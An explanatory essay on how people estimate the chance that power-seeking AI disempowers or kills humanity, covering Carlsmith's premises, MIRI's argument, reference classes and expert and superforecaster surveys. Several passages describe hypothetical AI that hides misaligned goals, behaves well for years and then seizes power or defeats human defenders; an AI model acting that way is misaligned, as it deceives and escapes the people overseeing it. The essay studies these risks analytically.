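*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Carlsmith, then an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, has in mind systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could do with power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

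He divides the route into six premises. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
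| Some of the systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

No figure is below 40%, but their product is about 5%. The two 40% figures lower it most. Carlsmith gives the third premise 40% partly because training systems against observable power-seeking might help a lot, and because ordinary testing should reveal many problems early. He gives the fifth 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from the loss of all human influence.

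Carlsmith calls these figures subjective and unstable. His low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. Raising each of the first five figures by about 15%, so that 40% becomes 46% and 80% becomes 92%, is enough to roughly double the product, to 10.4%. A reader who now takes the first two premises as true gets 9.9% by multiplying the other four figures.

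A recent reply to Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the same method. Both men work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, and their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for the claim in its title. A critical review posted online divides that claim into five stages:

- People build superintelligent AI that acts on its own: 90%.
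- Ordinary training fails to align it: 30%.
- More sophisticated alignment methods also fail: 30%.
- People don't shut the technology down after a near miss: 40%.
- The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone: 80%.

The product is 2.6%, which on this view makes catastrophe a tail event, but not a negligible one. The reviewer is optimistic compared with people who have studied the subject, but still finds this figure appalling and wants the world to do far more about the risk.

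### How often have similar things ended in extinction?

Forecasters often start with a reference class, a set of similar past events, and ask how often those events turned out badly. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collects reference classes for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at all kinds of mental work. The table gives his weighted average for the bad outcome in each class.

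| Reference class | Bad outcome | Average | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Other species die out | 6.7% | AI may be different in kind from an intelligent animal |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | Human extinction | 3.9% | No invention has caused extinction, so the starting assumption matters a great deal |
| Consumer products | Serious defect | 2.3% | A faulty car is very different from a misaligned AI |
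| AI systems so far | Death of eight billion people | 0.07% | The extrapolation is hard to defend |
| Other alleged threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | Human extinction | 0.005% | AI can act deliberately, so it may be more dangerous than an accident |

Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines and interprets the classes, with averages between 0.03% and 4%. He also estimates that AGI would come to control 5% to 60% of humanity's present resources, with averages of 16% to 26%. His comparisons for this second estimate include the share of land that humans use and the share of wealth that governments and companies hold.

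The second range describes a share of resources, not a probability of disaster, and AI could in theory control a large share to people's benefit. The extinction range leaves out permanent disempowerment. Freitas-Groff therefore expects the total existential risk to lie between the two ranges. He concludes that most reference classes give a reason for concern that doesn't depend on speculation about how AI will behave, though they don't support a probability of doom above 50%.

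The figure for inventions shows how much a starting assumption can matter. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical prior under which, after n threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance that the next one causes extinction is 0.5 ÷ (n + 1). Counting nine such inventions gives 5%, and counting 99 gives 0.5%. Neither count includes an extinction, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from deciding which inventions seemed threatening.

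Critics call this sort of dispute "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep choosing the reference class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that the exercise at least shows what people have to believe to reach a high or low estimate. Those who compare AI with new products or asteroids will worry much less than those who compare it with the arrival of humans, after which as many as two thirds of large animal species died out in some places. The exercise supports treating extinction as a tail risk, but only for people who don't already think one comparison is far better than the rest.

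### Warnings and second chances

The argument that these outcomes are unlikely also depends on people learning from smaller failures. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that misaligned systems will steal money, seize infrastructure or manipulate people on a large scale before any of them can disempower everyone, and that people will contain them. Each incident could lead to product recalls, new laws or international agreements, and a frightening one might lead to worldwide bans that seem unthinkable today. He notes that accidents contributed to large cuts in nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and that people have held back from cloning humans mainly for ethical reasons.

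Carlsmith also describes how correction could fail. If AI systems do more and more of AI research, their abilities may grow too fast for anyone to learn from one failure before the next. If safe methods are expensive, careful developers will fall behind careless ones. An AI with long-term goals might behave well for years, until other failures disrupted society so badly that the AI could seize power with little risk.

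Soares and Yudkowsky expect any warnings to come from much weaker systems, because they think an AI capable of killing everyone wouldn't reveal itself through a clumsy mistake. People might also draw the wrong lesson from those warnings. If terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, the leading companies might call for restrictions on everybody else and continue their own work. Their reviewer thinks it very unlikely that AI would go from harmless to world-ending without a dramatic failure in between, and expects governments to shut down a technology that had just killed millions of people.

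The reviewer's expectation is reasonable if AI improves steadily, but much less reassuring if the dangerous stage lasts only months. Warnings also help only if people act on them, and Carlsmith finds the world's slow response to climate change sobering. Gradual disempowerment might not produce a dramatic incident.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out in *AI Survival Stories* that if we rely on accidents to bring about a ban, preventing an accident could also prevent the ban. In their example, a safety device stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nobody is hurt, the research isn't banned, and ten years later a stronger system defeats the device and destroys humanity. They don't oppose preventing accidents, but they suggest that safety researchers should also prepare to use any that do happen as grounds for a ban.

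### Below even a serious tail

Some people think the risk is too small or too speculative to be central to policy. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a 2023 post in which Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, put his p(doom) below 1%. In 2019, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the human drive to dominate came from evolution, and that AI has no reason to share this drive unless somebody builds it in. Carlsmith answers that power helps with almost any goal, so a system that plans well might seek it without any such drive.

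In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They distinguish capability from power and argue that people can decide how much power to give AI systems. They class catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that we don't yet know whether the true risk is above zero. They recommend making society more resilient and don't offer a low probability of their own.

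Their account fits hospitals and banks better than it fits AI companies, which can use a new system for their own research on the day they finish training it. It also assumes that people will keep deciding how much power AI has, which the argument for gradual disempowerment disputes.

*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* defends probabilities far below 1%. It argues that probabilities in large systems often move very close to 0 or 1, although many people treat about 1% as the minimum for any strange possibility. For example, the chance that 20 fair coins all land heads is less than one in a million. The essay adds that every earlier scientific and industrial revolution ran into diminishing returns long before it produced anything like superintelligence.

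The coin example is a good reason not to treat 1% as a minimum probability, but it depends on the tosses being independent, and it doesn't show that the risk from AI is near 0 rather than near 1. The historical argument favours a low figure, but only if AI progress slows down in time.

Another sceptical argument, described in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), is that AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human frailty, so people could reduce the risk by dealing with the relevant weaknesses. Since they have other good reasons to do this, the sceptic concludes that there is little need to spend much on superintelligence scenarios. That conclusion is doubtful because, even if every catastrophe requires a human failing, somebody still has to study the scenarios to find out which failings would be fatal.

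Other critics refuse to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* objects that nobody has a framework for assigning probabilities to extinction, and that the AI developers who do so know very little about the fields where they imagine the disaster starting. But it doesn't dismiss their warnings, and it quotes Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, who thinks that Jacob Coxon's warning exaggerated the near-term danger but was still disconcerting and plausible. Critics who only decline to estimate the risk aren't calling it negligible or taking any other position on how likely it is.

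### Catastrophe as the default

Soares writes in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth will die. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) likewise calls human extinction "the expected outcome" of building superintelligence with the field's present understanding or methods. MIRI thinks a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still avert extinction.

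MIRI's argument has four main premises.

**AI will not stop at the human level.** Computers that learn to do a task usually go on to do it far better than people. MIRI's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no knowledge of the board game Go and could beat any human player three days later. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can add computing power far more easily than evolution could enlarge the human brain.

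The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people to machines. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that the argument for AI risk needs only this trend to continue past the human level. This answers the point about definitions, but the need for experiments could still slow an AI down, although it wouldn't stop one from surpassing people.

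**Superintelligence will pursue goals.** The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to object that an AI would have to want to kill us, and that it is far from obvious that AI wants anything. Defenders of the premise reply that an AI doesn't need feelings to pursue goals. A chess program, for example, finds winning moves without any desire to win. Companies are also building systems that carry out long plans, because customers will pay for them.

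Carlsmith gives a 20% chance that there won't be strong incentives to build APS systems, perhaps because collections of specialised tools would work just as well. The reviewer of Soares and Yudkowsky's book says that a system can have goals without pursuing them to the limit. Most people have goals, and hardly any of those goals require conquering the Earth. This seems the better objection, because one can accept that AI will plan and deny only that its plans will be boundless.

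**The goals will be wrong.** Soares and Yudkowsky compare training with evolution, which selected humans for having many descendants. Humans came to want things that used to help with that, such as sex, and invented contraception once they were clever enough. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful might acquire a different aim that happens to produce helpful behaviour during training. Once much more capable, it could satisfy that aim in ways its developers never intended.

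The reviewer replies that evolution never tried to make people care about descendants, whereas developers do try to make AI friendly. They can choose the situations in which they train it, penalise bad behaviour heavily, inspect its reasoning and start again if they dislike the result. Soares and Yudkowsky answer that methods which work on a weak system may fail on a far stronger one, and that nobody can safely test how an AI behaves when it really could take over. The two sides disagree most on this point. Soares and Yudkowsky put the chance that ordinary training would avoid catastrophic misalignment at about 0%, while the reviewer puts it at about 70%.

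**An AI with the wrong goals would be lethal.** People could interfere with its plans, and they use resources it could use. Soares and Yudkowsky expect it to defeat humanity with technology people haven't imagined, just as the Aztecs had never imagined guns. They compare this prediction to predicting that a chess computer will beat you, which you can do without knowing its moves.

The main objection, which Walsh raised, is that power takes more than intelligence. New weapons require experiments that people might notice, and there may be no cheap technology that could kill everyone. RAND researchers found it very hard to kill a population as large and scattered as ours. Carlsmith adds that being better than humans does not make an AI all-powerful, and that a rogue AI would face human defenders with AI systems of their own. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad attacks the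 mathematical support for the claim that AI systems with a wide variety of goals would seek power. He raises five challenges to the theorems on the subject, including a theorem that Soares helped to develop. Without the theorems, the claim could still be true, but it would rest on less formal arguments.

Someone who thinks each of the four premises is 80% likely, given the ones before it, would put the chance that all four are true at about 41%. This is far above Carlsmith's figure but well below near certainty. To reach a much higher figure, Soares and Yudkowsky must either be very confident in every premise or reject this way of calculating the probability.

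### Does multiplying stages understate the risk?

Yudkowsky criticizes what he calls the "multiple stage fallacy", in which a writer divides an event into many steps, gives each a modest probability, and gets a small product that reflects the method more than the event. Multiplying the probabilities is sound, and as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, it doesn't require the stages to be independent. But the probability of each stage must take full account of all the earlier ones having happened, and people get this wrong.

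Cappelen and colleagues list four ways humanity might survive: the science proves too hard, governments ban the research, AI systems turn out to have acceptable goals, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Catastrophe requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the previous ones failed, the chance of catastrophe is 6.25%. At 90% each it is about 66%, and at 10% each it is 1 in 10,000.

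Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that a person with no reason to prefer one answer to another should put the risk higher than this model first suggests. This can happen, for example, if we know only that the four safeguards are equally reliable and that their failure rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. The chance that the first fails is then 1/2. If it fails, we learn that the safeguards are probably poor, so the chance that the second fails rises to 2/3. If the failures continue, the chance rises to 3/4 for the third and 4/5 for the fourth. Multiplying these gives a 20% chance that all four fail, more than three times the answer we get by entering 50% for each safeguard.

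A similar correction may apply to Carlsmith's premises. If AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, then alignment methods, regulators and competitors have all done badly, and people should become more pessimistic about the next stage. Carlsmith lists failing to make this adjustment among the possible biases in his method. Another is that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the result. To check for this second bias, he compressed the argument into three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this is a weak test, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

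Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agrees that the risk is at least 5% but calls that number much too low. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that in Carlsmith's model six conditions must all hold for catastrophe to occur, while in Soares's any one of several conditions is enough. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* makes the related complaint that Carlsmith asks what it would take to cause a catastrophe, when he could have asked what it would take to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

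The choice of which outcome to break into steps matters because multiplying probabilities makes any long list of requirements look unlikely to be met. If safety required six things to go right, each with an 80% chance, the chance of safety would be only 26%. Pessimists can therefore use the same method as optimists to argue that catastrophe is likely.

Dung, commenting on Cappelen and colleagues, suggests estimating the risk in two ways, from an argument with premises for doom and from a list of survival stories. The argument covers only some of the ways doom could happen, so its estimate of the risk tends to be too low. The list omits some of the ways people could escape, so its estimate tends to be too high. For example, it may leave out the possibility that many rival AI systems might keep one another in check even if none of them were aligned. The true probability should lie between the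 two estimates, and if the supposed lower bound is above the upper one, at least one of them is wrong.

This is good advice, but the bounds are only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate them. The two methods must also cover the same period and outcome. Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years, over which even small risks accumulate.

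### Do several routes add up?

Every separate route to catastrophe adds to the total. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a simple case, in which doom means human extinction or permanent disempowerment:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance of transformative AI and p₂ the chance that it then takes over. The takeover can end badly if the AI is not well aligned, which has probability p₃, or if it is aligned but people can't correct it, which has probability p₄ given that it is aligned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p₁ is 80%, p₂ is 25%, p₃ is 50% and p₄ is 40%. Misalignment then contributes 10% and the inability to correct an aligned AI contributes 4%, for a total of 14%. The factor (1 − p₃) prevents double counting by limiting the second case to AI that is aligned.

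Estimates that cover only one route to catastrophe therefore leave out much of the risk. Carlsmith excludes catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people. The reviewer who put the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6% assigns about another 8% to extinction or permanent disempowerment from other uses of AI, so the reviewer's total is about four times the 2.6% figure.

Adding up the probabilities of separate scenarios can also mislead. A comment on the essay about low probabilities describes assigning small chances to several scenarios, such as a model that learns the wrong goal or a person who deliberately builds a destructive system, and summing them. The commenter then wonders whether each number is based on evidence or only on a reluctance to say zero. Ten scenarios at 0.5% each add up to 5%, even if nobody has a good reason for any of them. A new scenario should raise the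 total only if there is a reason to think it could happen and the other scenarios don't already cover it.

The arguments also concern different outcomes, extinction in MIRI's case and disempowerment in Carlsmith's. Neither gives much reason to expect irreversible collapse.

### Which way does uncertainty point?

Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, shows how a careful outsider might weigh these arguments. In 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who helped to write the taxonomy of omnicide, left mathematical research for AI safety and founded an institute for it. Gowers agreed to join its advisory panel, mainly because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) describes arguments as coming in layers. The bottom layer contains everyone's first objections, the next contains the standard replies, and the one above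 contains replies to those.

He decided that his own objections, including the one about wants, had mostly come from the bottom layer. He had avoided Soares and Yudkowsky's book, partly because he feared that reading it would leave him with new moral responsibilities. When he did read it, he finished within a day and thought it better than he had expected. But he remains far too uncertain to urge any particular position on his readers. His experience is a reason to distrust quick dismissals, but it doesn't show how likely catastrophe is, because an objection can have a well-known reply and still be right.

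People often treat uncertainty about whether AI will cause a catastrophe as a reason for optimism. They argue that nobody should be confident of doom, because the future is hard to predict, earlier predictions of human extinction were all wrong, and the argument for doom has several controversial steps. Pessimists reply that the effect of uncertainty depends on what happens by default. After decades of engineering, airliners are safe by default, and a crash usually takes several failures at once. A complicated new computer program normally fails the first time somebody runs it, and fixing one bug only exposes the next. Pessimists think AI is more like the new program, so they aren't reassured when its developers say they don't understand it.

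*AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) credits Cappelen and colleagues with reversing the usual starting point. People normally assume that humanity will survive and ask what could destroy it, but Cappelen and colleagues assume that powerful AI will destroy humanity and ask what could save it. This usefully exposes assumptions on the optimistic side, but it doesn't show that the pessimistic assumption is true. A pessimist still has to show that failure is to be expected when building superintelligence, as it is when running new software, and not a rare event, as it is when flying on an airliner.

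Doubt about one's own reasoning should also moderate extreme estimates, whether high or low. Suppose a pessimist's model gives a 99% chance of doom, but there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong in some way that saves everyone. The estimate falls to about 89%. A sceptic who is 99% sure that the risk is 0.1%, but allows a 1% chance that it is really 50%, should give about 0.6%, six times the original figure. The pessimist still expects doom and the sceptic still thinks it unlikely, but the sceptic's estimate changes by a much larger factor.

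An outsider who can't decide whether safety or failure is the default can give some weight to each. Suppose that, once somebody builds superintelligence, the risk of permanent catastrophe is 2% if safety is the default and 80% if failure is. A person who thinks there is a 10% chance that failure is the default should put the overall risk at 9.8%. Catastrophe becomes more likely than not only when that chance passes about 62%. To keep the overall risk below 3%, the person would have to be almost 99% sure that safety is the default.

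## What surveys and forecasts say

Published estimates of the risk from AI range from well under 1% to 99.99%. Much of that spread arises because the estimates cover different outcomes and periods.

Two organisations supply most of the systematic evidence. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys people who publish AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) collects predictions from AI experts and from superforecasters. The table below also includes forecasts from Metaculus (a website that combines its users' predictions), a survey of 59 AI safety leaders taken before a summit in February 2026, and two public statements from September 2026. Figures are medians unless marked otherwise.

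| Who answered | When | Outcome | Horizon | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Autumn 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | None | 5% (mean 16.2%) |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Same | None | None | 10% (mean 18.3%) |
| Superforecasters (FRI tournament) | June–October 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | None | 2.13% |
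| Superforecasters (FRI tournament) | June–October 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | None | 0.38% |
| AI experts (FRI tournament) | June–October 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | None | 12% |
| AI experts (FRI tournament) | June–October 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | None | 3% |
| Superforecasters (FRI panel) | May–June 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of people | 2100 | None | 2.4% |
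| Experts (FRI panel) | May–June 2026 | Same | 2100 | None | 5% |
| Experts (FRI panel) | May–June 2026 | Same | 2100 | Slow AI progress to 2030 | 2% |
| Experts (FRI panel) | May–June 2026 | Same | 2100 | Rapid AI progress to 2030 | 10% |
| Metaculus users | March 2026 | AI causes extinction or near-extinction | 2100 | None | About 3% (mean) |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | None | 25% (mean 34%) |
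| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |

### AI researchers

In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. The typical estimate of the chance of extremely bad outcomes was low, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Most respondents thought superhuman AI more likely to turn out well than badly, but 48% of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

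AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the 2,052 responses after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose by only about two points, which suggests a smaller change of opinion. Across all versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, just over the half needed for a median of 10%. About a quarter (26%) gave at least 25%.

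The results were already more than 18 months old when they appeared. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably also underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts looks for respondents.

### Experts and superforecasters

In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 forecasters spent several months in 2022 discussing the questions in teams, writing out their reasons and revising their answers, with prizes for good arguments. They still disagreed afterward, according to a summary by the institute and Rose Hadshar. The AI experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction by 2030, the superforecasters gave one chance in a million and the AI experts one in 5,000.

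Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so FRI scored participants partly on how well they predicted one another's answers. Those who did this best gave lower estimates. The top fifth of superforecasters put extinction by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%. These estimates would deserve more trust if people who predict others' opinions well also predict the distant future well, but there is little evidence either way. The top fifth of experts was also only five people, and the top superforecasters may have scored well just because they knew one another's views.

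FRI put similar questions to a new panel in 2026. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the panel's unconditional estimates of the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
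| Experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The superforecasters' estimate for 2030 rose tenfold, although the time left until 2030 had roughly halved. Their long-run estimates barely changed. The experts' long-run estimates fell by more than half, which is surprising after four years of rapid AI progress. But only about 30 AI experts answered in 2022, and the 2026 panel was a different group, so the fall may be due more to the change in participants than to experts changing their minds.

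Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of this by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public. Yet superforecasters gave only about half the experts' probability to a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. They evidently expect AI to cause serious harm, but doubt that the harm would grow to that scale.

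The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also ran a smaller project with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. These estimates differ by a factor of more than 160 even though they cover the same outcome and period, so differences in wording can't explain the whole disagreement. The two groups then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most.

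### People who work on AI safety

The 59 safety leaders gave the highest typical estimate of any group in the table. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine leaders gave 70% or more. The question didn't mention AI, so the answers also cover the risk from nuclear war and every other danger, although the leaders probably had mainly AI in mind.

These respondents had chosen to work on existential risk, which people seldom do if they think the risk is tiny. One commenter complained that the summit's organisers had chosen guests partly because they shared the organisers' views, given them essays by prominent members of the same circle, and then surveyed them. The organisers agreed that the group was selective but thought the essays had influenced the answers less than the commenter supposed.

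Interviews with people inside the AI companies also draw on an unrepresentative sample. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, describes a series in which the nonprofit Palisade Research interviewed 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for the first two, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at no less than 10%, which he called "ridiculously high". Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews show that some well-informed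 insiders are very worried, but not how common their views are.

### The statements of September 2026

The public argument in September 2026 began when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He complained that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and suggested agreements to slow down or even a temporary ban on making AI more capable. His warning described what other people in the industry believe and gave no probability, and he didn't say that existing models could kill everyone.

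Hubinger gave a more specific estimate of 10%, but published no calculation behind it. Financial Express notes that this was his personal view and that Anthropic has not adopted it. He considers the risk from today's models low. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as worrying about superintelligence that arises when AI systems build better AI systems. He thought Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning such a system.

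Hinton's statement was weaker than many reports of it suggest. When the BBC's *Newsnight* asked him about a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, he agreed that it didn't seem unreasonable, and added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". He might have said the same of 3% or 20%. According to Axios, he had earlier told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

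Hubinger's figure is still much higher than the FRI panel's. The panel's median expert gave a 2% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger gave at least five times that probability to a much worse outcome, in less than half the time.

The public was already uneasy when the warnings came out. A week later, the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. "Moderate" can't be converted into a probability, so the poll can't be compared with the estimates in the table.

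### One label, several outcomes

People often call all these figures p(doom), which makes it easy to mistake one outcome for another. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that the term is ambiguous but still describes the researchers' mean answer of 14.4% in the 2023 survey as "extinction risk within 100 years". The survey question was about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

Papers and news articles often misstate forecasts. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives Ord's estimate of one in six as the probability of human extinction by 2100, but his figure covers any existential catastrophe over about a century, not only extinction. He attributes about ten percentage points of it to AI. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "this decade", which shortens the period his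 forecast covers by about six years.

Estimates by well-known people are even harder to compare, and their average would have no clear meaning. Axios lists Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20% and Dario Amodei at 10% to 25%, though Amodei's range is for a "catastrophic outcome". The Axios list has no number for Yann LeCun, who said only that doom was much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

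### Why the estimates differ

Survey estimates depend heavily on who is asked. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gave a mean estimate of 50.5%, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes a split among experts between those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent.

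*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts know little about the central ideas of AI safety. Worried people can take this as evidence that low risk estimates come from ignorance, but sceptics can reply that people who were already worried are more likely to study the subject. Both explanations are probably partly true.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median answer of 10% from 241 models given the same question as the researchers. The middle 90% of the models' answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The models' answers aren't an independent check on the researchers' estimates, because the models had probably learned from the published surveys. Their developers' training choices may also have affected the answers.

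Estimates depend on the outcome being forecast nearly as much as on who is asked. In FRI's 2022 tournament, the experts' figure for a catastrophe by 2100 was four times their figure for extinction, and the superforecasters' was nearly six times. AI Impacts combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, so its results don't show how respondents would divide their estimates between the two. Several of the safety leaders said they would divide theirs very unevenly. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they are today no longer existed.

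Small changes in wording can produce inconsistent answers. AI Impacts randomly assigns its respondents one of three versions of the extinction question. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for the general version but 10% for the version limited to humans failing to control AI. A failure of control is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so its probability can't be higher than the total. Different people answered each version, so the inconsistency is between the groups' medians rather than in any individual's answers.

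The order and format of questions may also affect the answers. Researchers in the 2024 round expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but didn't expect every occupation to be automatable until 2098. AI Impacts doesn't know why the dates are so far apart. One possible reason is that the question about all occupations comes after questions about particular jobs, and thinking about surgeons or truck drivers might make full automation seem harder.

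In an earlier FRI study, some respondents first read about rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. A reduction of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

The same people also give very different estimates for different time horizons. In 2022 the experts' estimate of an AI catastrophe was 0.35% by 2030 and 12% by 2100, about 34 times as high. Hubinger's ten-year figure therefore can't be compared directly with an estimate for the century.

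Estimates of risk by a fixed date rise when advanced AI is expected sooner, because dangerous AI could then exist for more of the years before that date. In 2016, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061, and by the end of 2024 that date had moved to 2042. After FRI's 2022 tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median 1% chance of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Without that assumption, their median for AI-caused extinction was 0.225%. The experts' median was 6% with the assumption and 2% without it.

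But timelines can't directly explain the rise in AI Impacts' main figure, because that question has no deadline. An earlier arrival would raise it only if respondents thought people would have less time to prepare. Both the optimists and the pessimists on FRI's 2026 panel thought rapid progress would be more dangerous because governments and society would have less time to adapt.

### Do the surveys exaggerate?

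*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an article in Scientific American, criticised the AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that many questions adopted the viewpoint of people who fear extinction, and that some told respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at everything. He also doubted that most respondents were analysing the risk carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen.

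Other critics thought the AI Impacts sample was unrepresentative. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, noted that the survey left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, and suspected that busy senior researchers were less likely to reply. Some critics also pointed to AI Impacts' funding from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that focuses heavily on existential risk.

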